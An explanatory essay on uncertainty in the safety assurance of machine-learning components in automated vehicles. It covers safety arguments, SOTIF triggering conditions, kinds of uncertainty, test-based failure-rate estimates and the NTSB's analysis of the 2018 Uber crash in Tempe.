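# Uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine learning in open environments, and how to grade confidence in the argument

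## Safety arguments, open environments and learned components

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing that a system that could hurt people is safe enough to use. In many industries, a developer has to make this case in writing, and others have to review and accept it before the system goes into service. This is familiar work for an airbag or a stability control system, because engineers can specify what the device must do, know how its parts fail, and have tests that the industry trusts.

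It is harder to argue that automated vehicles and mobile robots are safe, because they operate in surroundings that nobody can describe completely and rely on components trained on data instead of programmed rule by rule. Any such argument rests on incomplete knowledge of the environment, the data and the machine itself. Researchers call the resulting doubt *assurance uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid, and whether it will stay so over time.

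### The parts of a safety argument

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of the vocabulary standard 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim that already holds or is meant to hold later. A team's feeling of certainty about its product is not enough. Assurance also requires a definite claim. This is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about whether the property stays within those limits, for a given period and under given conditions. "The car is safe" does not qualify because it sets no such limits. "In dry daylight the camera detects at least 99 in 100 pedestrians within 40 metres" is closer, but it still lacks a period and any indication of how far to trust the figure.

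An assurance argument is the reasoning that connects evidence and assumptions to a claim. In ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, an argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. These are standards for deductive arguments, and safety arguments rarely meet them in practice. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that most safety assurance is inductive. Engineers infer how a design will behave from what they have observed about it, so some doubt always remains.

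Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. One common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the elements. The table applies them to a small argument about a robot cell in a factory, adapting several of the standard's sample statements.

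| Element | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot cell is acceptably safe to operate |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals | Argue that the design eliminates every hazard |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a goal or strategy | The list of hazards the team has identified |
| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The team has identified all credible hazards |
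| Sub-goal | A narrower claim that supports the goal | The design eliminates hazard H1, the arm striking a worker |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The fault tree for hazard H1 |

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. Here it supports the claim about hazard H1. That claim and similar claims about the other hazards together support the claim about the whole cell. By drawing the arrows, the author asserts that the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. SCSC states that using the notation does not make an argument true, and that readers have to decide for themselves how far to believe it. The 2021 version of the notation also introduced marks called assurance claim points, where an author can attach a separate justification for trusting a particular piece of context, evidence or inference.

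The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. The top goal concerns every hazard, but the sub-goals deal only with those on the list. If the team has overlooked a hazard, the cell may still injure someone even when all the sub-goals are true and all the evidence is flawless. Engineers can defend the assumption quite well for a fenced robot with a fixed set of movements, but they cannot for a car in city traffic. Many of the difficulties discussed below result from this unsupported assumption.

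### Harm with nothing broken

The fault tree belongs to an older model of safety in which harm begins when a part fails. The car industry's standard for this model, ISO 26262, covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it list the hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, derive safety goals from them, and guard against the random hardware failures and systematic faults, such as software bugs, that could violate those goals. The approach assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. The first edition explicitly excluded the nominal performance of these systems from its scope.

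That premise fails for vehicles that have to perceive their surroundings. An emergency braking system on a motorway might mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard, even though no component has failed and the software runs as written. This example comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers hazards of this kind under the heading *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

ISO traces such hazards to a *functional insufficiency* in the specification or the technology. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the definition of safe behaviour or of the conditions that require it. One of ISO's examples is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification, which leaves the system with no appropriate way to handle it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. Either may have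 no effect for years until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in the traffic situation, exposes it. In the braking example, the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in recognising objects, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign, on that road, look like a vehicle.

Several triggering conditions may have to coincide before anyone gets hurt. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, with a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, one triggering condition, such as worn lane markings, must expose a weakness in the sensing and send the car on a wrong path while the driver is inattentive. Another, such as sunglasses, must expose a weakness in the monitoring camera, so that the system fails to notice the inattention.

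ISO addresses the hazards of a poor classifier in a separate standard from ISO 26262, though it concedes that a poor classifier could be considered a systematic design error, which ISO 26262 already covers. It keeps the standards separate because the remedies differ. The measures in ISO 26262 deal with departures from the intended function, but in these cases the danger comes from the intended function itself or from the best available implementation of it.

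*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes the work that follows from the SOTIF model. Engineers search for triggering conditions and either handle each one they find in the design or exclude it by restricting where and when the system may operate. Lighting that interferes with a camera is a fairly obvious example of a *known* triggering condition. *Unknown* triggering conditions are those nobody has yet discovered, so a developer can argue only that they are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and Herd suggest that, for a learned component, the known conditions are inputs that engineers already know will expose a weakness in the model. The unknown ones are inputs missing from both training and testing, perhaps because someone thought a feature irrelevant or because the world has since changed.

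Burton and McDermid doubt that the argument about unlikelihood is very strong by itself. ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "few enough", and many of the remaining conditions are complex combinations of environment and system states that are difficult or impossible to predict. They therefore also want systems to be resilient, meaning able to absorb unforeseen events. Their criticism seems fair, because nobody can tell from a list of known triggering conditions, however long, how many are missing.

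### The factory cell and the street

How many are missing depends heavily on where the system works. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term *open context* for an environment that designers cannot fully specify in advance, because it is too complex at any given moment and keeps changing. The obstacle is the limits of the developers' knowledge. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* also ties uncertainty in the environment to how familiar the developers are with the place of deployment, not to how well the sensors perceive it.

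A robot cell in a factory is near the closed end of the scale. A fence keeps people out, the lighting hardly varies, and parts arrive in known shapes at known positions. Anything new enters the cell only when somebody decides that it should, and they can revise the safety argument beforehand. Burton and McDermid note that systems described as "fully autonomous" already run in factories and on railways, where the surroundings are relatively controlled. They regard openness as a matter of degree, and expect that engineers will be able to manage more of it safely as methods improve.

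The developer has no such control over an urban street. Burton and colleagues describe a crowded place where users differ in shape, size, speed and ability, and where new forms of transport keep appearing. People will also change how they behave around automated vehicles. Pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them, in which case the cars would have changed the conditions their designers studied.

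Developers respond by limiting the conditions for which they design a system, and they call the stated set of conditions its *operational design domain* (ODD). An ODD can cover place, time, weather and the state of the vehicle, such as its speed. A driverless shuttle's ODD might be certain mapped streets, by day, without snow and at speeds below 30 kilometres an hour. On the usual scale of driving automation, levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD, and only level 5, full automation, has an unlimited one.

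An ODD limits the situations a system has to handle, but unexpected ones can still occur within it. The shuttle's domain excludes snow, but a carnival procession, a fallen tree or a man carrying a mirror can still appear on a mapped street in dry weather. A system may also end up operating outside its ODD. ISO gives the example of a driver who switches on a motorway function in town, where the car does not react to a stop sign. It counts this as foreseeable misuse, which the developer must consider as a potential triggering condition.

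### Components that nobody wrote line by line

Machine learning appeals to developers here because they do not have to describe what every street user looks like. In *supervised learning*, engineers gather examples, such as camera images, and people label each one with the right answer, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program repeatedly runs the images through the model, measures how far its output is from the labels, and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then test the model on labelled images they kept out of training and count its mistakes.

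When a neural network is trained to detect pedestrians, nobody writes down what a pedestrian is. A reviewer can check each instruction in a conventional program against a requirement, but has no requirement to compare with an individual value in a trained network. Burton and Herd treat the chosen datasets as an implicit specification, since the examples stand in for the missing definition. If a set of street images includes no wheelchair users, the specification therefore has a gap, much like a missing clause in a written requirement but harder to spot. Wrong labels damage the specification in a similar way.

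Burton and colleagues see a paradox in this. Learning seems to let developers do without a specification they could not have written, but they face the same difficulty when they have to show that the learned behaviour is what they meant. Burton and colleagues give the example of a detector that assigns an 83% probability to part of a video frame containing a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, that probability drops to 26%, and the detector assigns 67% to a road sign. A score averaged over thousands of test images does not show when this will happen. The percentages are also unreliable because, as Burton and Herd note, a network's stated probability need not match how often it is right. The test score applies to the road only to the extent that the test images resemble what the car will meet there.

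### Three kinds of uncertainty

The gaps in a developer's knowledge differ in kind, and what helps with one may be useless against another.

*Aleatory uncertainty* (often written "aleatoric") is randomness in the physical world as the system observes it. For example, rain scatters the pulses of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, so two scans of the same parked car differ slightly. Further study of the car will not remove this variation, but engineers can measure it and describe it with a probability distribution.

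*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from inadequacies in the models that people or machines use to interpret the world. If almost all of a detector's training images show full daylight, its behaviour at dusk is hard to predict. More knowledge helps reduce this uncertainty, so the team can collect images taken at dusk, retrain the detector and test it again.

*Ontological uncertainty* is complete ignorance of something relevant. The model does not represent it, and the people assuring the system do not know that anything is missing. For example, a detector built before electric scooters reached a city might have categories only for pedestrians and cyclists. A scooter rider, standing upright and moving at 20 kilometres an hour, fits neither, and the designers would have had no reason to test for one. Burton and McDermid conclude that only measures external to the system can resolve this uncertainty.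 In this example, someone outside the system has to notice the scooters and report them.

These labels describe what is known at a particular time, so they can change. Once an engineer has read the first incident report about scooters, the uncertainty about them is epistemic, and an unknown triggering condition has become a known one. Until then, the evidence shows no sign of the problem. Sensor noise widens the spread of test results, and a shortage of dusk images may appear as a poor score at dusk, but a test set without scooters produces the same good score however many scooters are on the streets.

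### What people mean and what they can specify

Some of the missing knowledge concerns what people want from the machine, rather than the world it operates in. Burton and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between intended and specified behaviour. The gap arises when intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the specification. For example, people want an automated car to drive considerately past a school. A human driver knows without instruction that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it, and that crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van is usually sensible. The specification covers such expectations only if somebody thought of them and managed to state them exactly.

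Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity and unpredictability of both the environment and the system, and to the growing transfer of decisions from people to machines. The transfer of decisions is perhaps the least obvious cause. An incomplete specification does limited damage while a driver is ready to take over, because the driver can use judgement in cases the specification leaves out. Without a backup driver, the specification has to define what the car does in every situation, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

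Developers of any complex system face a version of this problem, and they have long used requirements reviews and representative field tests to address it. Those methods address a distinction that ISO/IEC/IEEE also draw, between justified confidence that the system, as specified, meets real needs and justified confidence that the finished system meets its specification. Evidence that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification meets real needs. For example, a car can follow its specification exactly and still drive past the school in a way that no parent would accept.

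The measures that Burton and colleagues list for narrowing the gap all have drawbacks. A manufacturer can restrict the car to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather and forbid overtaking, or confine it to urban areas with detailed maps and plenty of validation data, but either restriction makes the car less useful. The manufacturer can also limit machine learning to narrow, well-defined tasks and check the results against parallel sensors, but this requires many more components and raises the overall cost.

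## How uncertainty about the environment, the data and the system reaches the argument

None of these restrictions removes all doubt about a system, so developers need to know where the remaining doubt comes from and how it weakens the safety argument. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd trace it to three sources, adapted from Lovell's 1995 taxonomy for decision-makers of any kind.

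Lovell attributed uncertainty to the world, the evidence about it and the decision-maker. The world is complex and changeable, and the people in it act unpredictably. Evidence can be imprecise, incomplete or ambiguous, and the people who supply it may be mistaken or lying. Decision-makers have limited time and memory, misread evidence and hold false beliefs about how things work.

Burton and Herd keep this structure but rename its parts to suit machines. They call the world the *environment*, the decision-maker the *technical system*, and the evidence *observations*, because "evidence" already has another meaning in safety arguments. For an automated car, the environment is the traffic, the observations come from sensors with limited range and resolution, and the technical system is the mixture of programmed rules and learned models that interprets the observations and chooses an action.

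They then apply the scheme to a learned component. Environment uncertainty concerns the task and the *input space*, meaning every input the model could receive. Observation uncertainty concerns the data that developers use for training and testing, and system uncertainty concerns the trained model. "Observations" here are data the developers collected beforehand, whereas earlier they were what the car's sensors pick up on the road. A better camera may improve what the sensors pick up without fixing a dataset that contains no wheelchair users.

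Uncertainty about the environment, the data or the system can lead to assurance uncertainty. Burton and Herd interpret assurance uncertainty as another kind of observation uncertainty. The safety team observes the system through tests and analyses, much as a car observes the street through its sensors, and the team's view can be just as incomplete.

### How missing knowledge becomes an insufficiency

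Uncertainty about the environment mainly produces specification insufficiencies. Developers who cannot describe every input cannot state every assumption or every safe response. They also have to translate a goal for the whole vehicle, such as avoiding collisions, into measurable properties of the model, each with a threshold. Burton and Herd warn that the weaknesses these properties should guard against may become apparent only during testing or operation. Developers also have no agreed behaviour to specify if people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

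Uncertainty about the data can produce both kinds of insufficiency. A gap in the training images is a gap in the implicit specification, and a model trained on them will probably perform poorly on whatever is missing. If the test images have the same gap, testing will not reveal the weakness, as with the electric scooters.

Uncertainty about the system concerns performance insufficiencies, such as a model failing to generalise to new inputs or reacting very differently to two nearly identical ones. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a network classified a monkey as a person after researchers overlaid a guitar on the picture. Burton and Herd argue that a model performs best when its complexity suits the task. A very flexible network may learn noise from a simple task, while a model that is too simple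 misses relations that matter.

The table shows the claims that Burton and Herd use to address each source in a safety argument.

| Source | Main insufficiency | Claim that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Incomplete specification of inputs or safe behaviour | The safety requirements on the model are complete and consistent |
| Observations | Gaps and errors in the data | The data is sufficient to train the model and to demonstrate its performance |
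| Technical system | Poor generalisation or robustness | The design can meet the requirements, and evaluation shows that the trained model does |
| Changes and discoveries in service | Any of the above | Technical and organisational measures deal with insufficiencies that emerge in operation |

### The safety contract

Burton and Herd express the claim at the top of such an argument as a *safety contract*. Let *I* be the set of all possible inputs and *M* the model, so that *M(i)* is its output for input *i*. *A* stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions and *G* for the guarantees, the conditions that the output has to meet. The contract is then:

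> For every input *i* in *I*: if *A(i)* holds, then *G(i, M(i))* holds.

For a camera system, *A* might require daylight and a clean lens, and *G* might require the model to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the guarantee "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Developers have to define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the model should detect one, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate without doing something unsafe.

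An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. If *A* excludes snow, a model that fails whenever it snows can still fulfil the contract. As Burton notes, the developer therefore needs a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and remain so in operation.

No realistic model will meet its guarantees for every input, so the next step replaces "every" with a probability. Let *p(i)* be the probability of input *i* in the operational design domain, with all the probabilities adding up to one. Adding up *p(i)* over the inputs that satisfy *A* gives Pr(*A*). Adding it up over only those inputs that satisfy *A* and for which the output also satisfies *G* gives Pr(*A* and *G*). The model is acceptably safe if:

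> Pr(*A* and *G*) ÷ Pr(*A*) ≥ *AC*

The left side is the probability that the model meets its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. *AC*, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest such probability that people will tolerate. An *AC* of 0.999 allows the model to fail on at most one in a thousand inputs under the assumed conditions.

This formula weights inputs by how often they occur but not by how much harm a failure would do. Abrecht and colleagues note that safety engineers typically treat risk as exposure times severity, and that the input distribution captures only exposure. If one guarantee covers all objects, missing a child ten metres ahead and misplacing a distant parked van each count as one failure. Burton's version partly deals with this by allowing different guarantees for different safety goals. It also allows limits on how failures cluster, since a car may cope with one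 missed video frame but not twenty in a row.

### From the contract to a test result

Nobody can calculate the left side of that formula for city driving, because nobody knows *p(i)*. Developers have to estimate it from a finite sample of test inputs, using an estimated failure rate λ:

> λ = (test inputs that satisfy *A* but fail *G*) ÷ (test inputs that satisfy *A*)

They then check whether 1 − λ ≥ *AC*. Every test input now counts equally, which works if the sample mirrors operation, because common situations then appear in it more often. Burton therefore wants test inputs that represent the operating domain, but also ones that can reveal failures, such as edge cases. These aims partly conflict. A test set full of edge cases no longer mirrors normal traffic, so developers cannot use its raw failure rate to estimate the failure rate on the road.

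The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more precise the estimate has to be. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs, a team needs to test it on about 30,000 independent inputs without a failure, and consecutive frames from one video do not count as independent.

There is a further difficulty, which is that developers often cannot measure *G* directly. They measure other properties, *P*, which they believe are related to it. One example is robustness to sensor noise. Another is calibration, meaning that about 80% of the objects a model detects with a confidence of 0.8 should be real detections. The argument then relies on this approximation:

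> (test inputs that satisfy *A* and *P*) ÷ (test inputs that satisfy *A*) ≈ Pr(*A* and *G*) ÷ Pr(*A*)

The approximation replaces the real mix of situations with a sample, and the guarantees with properties that developers can measure. Both sides are success rates, so subtracting each from 1 gives the estimated and actual failure rates.

### What opens the assurance gap

Burton and Herd use the term *assurance gap* for the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate that occurs in operation. Because developers don't know the size of this gap, they can't correct the estimate for it and have to combine statistics with qualitative reasons for believing that the underlying assumptions are appropriate. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling variation within the population that the team sampled, but it cannot show that the team chose the right population.

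The mix of inputs may differ from what the developers assumed, or change later. Abrecht and colleagues mention the seasons, ageing sensors, and new fashions and technologies as causes of drift.

Poor sampling can also create the gap. If nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and the test set, the test partly measures memorization. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage and note that Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, assigns each city to only one of its subsets. Wrong labels can make a model look better or worse than it is. Images from a different camera or a simulator may not resemble those the model will receive on the road.

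The measured properties may also fail to reflect the hazard. An average score usually gives a pedestrian 80 metres away the same weight as one directly in front of the car, and it does not show whether the model missed one person in ten consecutive frames or ten people in one frame each. A single score may also be too favourable, since Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found in experiments that single estimates of common metrics tend to overstate how well a model performs.

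### A worked example, and a real detector

The following example is invented. A model fails on 0.1% of common scenes and on 20% of rare ones. Its developers test it on 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are rare, because rare scenes make up 0.1% of driving in the region where they collected the data. They should expect about 100 failures on the common scenes and 20 on the rare ones, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.12%. If the cars operate in that region, the estimate is right:

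> 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.12%

The operator then sends the cars to a city where rare scenes make up 2% of driving:

> 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.50%

The true failure rate is now about four times the estimate. The acceptance criterion is 99.8%, so the model passes its test at 99.88% but falls short on the road at 99.50%. The model has not changed, and repeating the test would give roughly the same 0.12% failure rate. Testing on ten times as many scenes from the original region would only narrow the confidence interval around that incorrect estimate.

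The developers could also choose the wrong repair. Most failures in their test occur in common scenes, so halving the failure rate on those scenes cuts the estimated overall rate from 0.12% to 0.07%, while halving it on rare scenes cuts the estimate only to 0.11%. In the city, however, rare scenes cause about four in five failures. Halving the failure rate on common scenes there reduces the true overall rate from 0.50% to 0.45%, while halving it on rare scenes reduces the overall rate to 0.30%.

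If the developers learn that rare scenes make up 2% of driving in the city, they can redo the calculation, provided they recorded results for the two kinds of scene separately. The answer will still be rough, because 20 failures in 100 rare scenes are compatible with a failure rate between about 13% and 29%, which puts the overall rate in the city between about 0.36% and 0.68%.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep this kind of separate record for a real detector in *CUBICS*. They trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and sorted its results on the validation images by weather and time of day. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of the 24,650 people in those images, almost the same share as in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 out of 22. Those 22 people are just under 0.1% of the total, so missing all of them would hardly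 have changed the overall figure.

Herd and colleagues then combine the separate results into one figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The expected detection rate stays at 65.3%, as expected when the weights come from the same images, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple pooled figure. Both uncertainties are still tiny (0.0017 and 0.00008 on a scale from zero to one), so the separate results seem more useful to an engineer than the combined one. Because so few people appear in fog, Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in fog or collecting more data there.

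Their method requires someone to decide beforehand which conditions matter, and it assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each. The average would hide the effect of any relevant condition that nobody labelled. Wrong labels also distort the estimates, especially where data is scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog at dawn, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog.

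### Which uncertainty more work can remove

Burton and Herd's three sources show where uncertainty enters, but not whether further work would reduce it. That depends more on whether the uncertainty is aleatory (randomness), epistemic (known gaps in knowledge) or ontological (not knowing that something relevant exists). In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) use this distinction to choose remedies.

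They attribute uncertainty to the models that people use to describe the world, and illustrate this with a universe containing only two planets. An astronomer who treats the planets as points, and knows their masses, starting positions and speeds, can calculate all their later positions from Newton's laws. A second astronomer records where the planets appear and can state only the probability of finding one in a given region. This second description has aleatory uncertainty, although the planets are the same. If the second astronomer has made too few observations to know the probabilities accurately, there is also epistemic uncertainty. The first astronomer has epistemic uncertainty too if the planets are lumpy, because treating them as points is then inexact. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility of a third planet that neither astronomer has thought of, and that they would notice only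 when the orbits stopped matching their predictions.

Some apparent randomness may therefore disappear under a better description. The detector's misses in the pooled driving data look random, at a rate of about 35%, but recording the weather shows that some of them depend on fog.

Gansch and Adee sort the remedies into four groups:

- *Prevention* avoids uncertainty, for instance through a simpler design or a narrower operational design domain.
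- *Removal* reduces it, through safety analysis during development and observation in the field after release.
- *Tolerance* lets the system cope with what remains, for instance with overlapping sensors or models that report their own uncertainty.
- *Forecasting* estimates how much remains, so that the developer can decide about release.

They recommend prevention first, because it makes the other measures unnecessary. They think tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They consider observation in the field better suited to this kind of uncertainty.

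Gansch and Adee also show how a safety analysis can account for unknown objects. Their example is a classifier with categories only for cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The classifier returns "none" for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the unknown objects. On these figures, unknown objects cause more than 60% of the "none" results. (Their probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but the missing tenth makes little difference here.) More testing would show how often the classifier confuses cars with pedestrians, but to deal with the unknown objects, developers would need to study the domain more widely and add categories.

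The 10% is a guess, however, and the true share of unknown objects could be very different. Analysts who can estimate that share are also no longer completely ignorant of those objects. The entry is probably most useful as a prompt to keep looking. For a lidar-based vehicle detector, Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, later used statistical tests to look for triggering conditions that the experts' model of missed detections had left out. Adee added traffic density to the model as a result.

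### Who has to act

Uncertainty can also be divided by who can do something about it. Burton and McDermid distinguish *specification uncertainty*, about what counts as safe behaviour and tolerable risk, from *technical uncertainty*, about how the components will perform. Technical uncertainty includes sensors that degrade in bad weather, variable actuators and security vulnerabilities. Their third category is *assurance uncertainty*. They have no separate category for data, so a labelling error is harder to place than in Burton and Herd's scheme.

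Burton and McDermid also look for causes of uncertainty in management and regulation, as well as in engineering, and suggest how a regulator might interpret accident figures. If one manufacturer's cars exceed the accident target, the regulator might work with that manufacturer to reduce its assurance uncertainty. If every manufacturer's cars exceed it, the regulator might conclude that the specification is at fault and revise the rules. This is a sensible first guess but not a reliable diagnosis, because several manufacturers could share a technical weakness, for instance if they buy the same sensor or train on the same public data.

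Disagreement about tolerable risk also differs in kind from ignorance about traffic. Bradley and Drechsler's *Types of uncertainty* (2014) separates ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world from *ethical uncertainty*, in which someone cannot assign precise values to the consequences. A manufacturer could know exactly how often its cars would brake unnecessarily and how often they would brake too late, and still not know which mix of the two errors to prefer. This makes it hard to set *AC* in the safety contract. Bradley and Drechsler also describe *state space uncertainty*, in which someone cannot list every possible state, and this makes it hard to define *I*.

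Abrecht and colleagues work at the level of engineering teams. They list fourteen safety concerns about deep learning in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | The data covers too little of the operating domain; the world changes |
| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage, poor labels, data from a different camera |
| Characteristics of deep neural networks | Brittleness, unreliable confidence values, incomprehensible reasoning |
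| Analysis and evaluation | Metrics that ignore safety, unknown behaviour in rare cases |

The first three groups roughly match uncertainty about the environment, the observations and the system, and the fourth is close to assurance uncertainty. Abrecht and colleagues regard only the second and third groups as specific to deep learning, because any component for automated driving has to cope with the open world and be evaluated.

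This is the most practical of the lists, because each entry is narrow enough to assign to a team. For example, it separates drift caused by changes in the world, which developers cannot control, from a mismatch caused by their own choice of camera. Abrecht and colleagues leave out remedies because one remedy may serve several concerns and one concern may need several remedies. They also assume that the system and its intended use are fixed, so a driver who uses a motorway system on a mountain road is outside their scope.

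### Doubt about the argument and danger on the road

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, worry that engineers blame too much on AI. They accept Burton and Herd's three sources of uncertainty but separate what any automated vehicle would face in an open context from what learned components add. They place the need to define the input space carefully in the first group, because a conventional program driving on the same street would need it too. They place flawed datasets and opaque, unstable models in the second.

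Their hypothetical case study starts with the behaviour of the whole vehicle. An automated car is driving past parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The hazardous behaviour is staying in lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. Nolte and colleagues trace it to a specification that does not mention hidden areas where pedestrians might be. The analysis so far applies to any automated car, however it is built. They then derive a requirement for the learned component, that its training data must contain labelled hidden areas. A team that started from the detector's score might have missed this requirement, because a detector can perform well on visible pedestrians while the car drives too fast past places where others may be hidden.

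They also redraw Burton and Herd's diagram of the sources of uncertainty, replacing assurance uncertainty with *residual risk*. They justify this with ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The change keeps attention on the people who might get hurt and reminds engineers that they can reduce the risk but never eliminate it.

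Assurance uncertainty and residual risk are not always interchangeable, though. Suppose two identical cars operate in the same city, one after tests on 1,000 scenes and the other after tests on a million. They pose the same danger to a pedestrian, but the argument for the second car is much better supported. Assurance uncertainty captures that difference, while residual risk does so only if the term covers what people know about the danger as well as the danger itself. The danger can also be high when there is little uncertainty about it, as when excellent evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that a car is too dangerous to use.

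Nolte and colleagues make a stronger case that a link is missing between the vehicle's safety requirements and its learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and written the resulting requirements. It gives no specific method for tracing those requirements down to the learned components. Nolte and colleagues suggest describing the abilities a vehicle needs, such as responding to hidden pedestrians, and deriving the pass marks for each component from these. They present this as a starting point that still needs refinement and validation. Until engineers have such a method, their choice of the properties *P* will rest largely on judgement.

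## Driving failures traced to their sources of uncertainty

Nolte and colleagues' case study involved a hypothetical pedestrian who was hidden from view. In a real crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman whom its sensors had detected more than five seconds earlier. At about 10 p.m., she was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road where there was no crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with a driving system still under development, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

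The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is detailed enough for readers to ask, for each finding, whether the missing knowledge concerned the environment, the data or the technical system. More recent failures of Waymo's driverless taxis are harder to analyze this way, because most of what outsiders know about their causes comes from the company.

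### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue in its lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's previous positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

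The table shows how the software interpreted the woman as the car approached at about 70 kilometres an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
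| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

The woman was crossing from left to right, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. When it kept the same label, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a cyclist would. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

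Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but even the correct label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

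The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In such cases the software held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The human supervisor could take over during that second, but received no alert. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

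The four seconds of wrong predictions before the one-second delay probably mattered more than the delay itself. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only to about 50 or 55 kilometres an hour, because the brakes would have built up force too slowly.

### The supervisor and the company

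Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's risk assessment, oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

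Her inattention was also predictable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and miss more when failures are rare. A human supervisor may therefore become less reliable as the system improves. Yet Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018.

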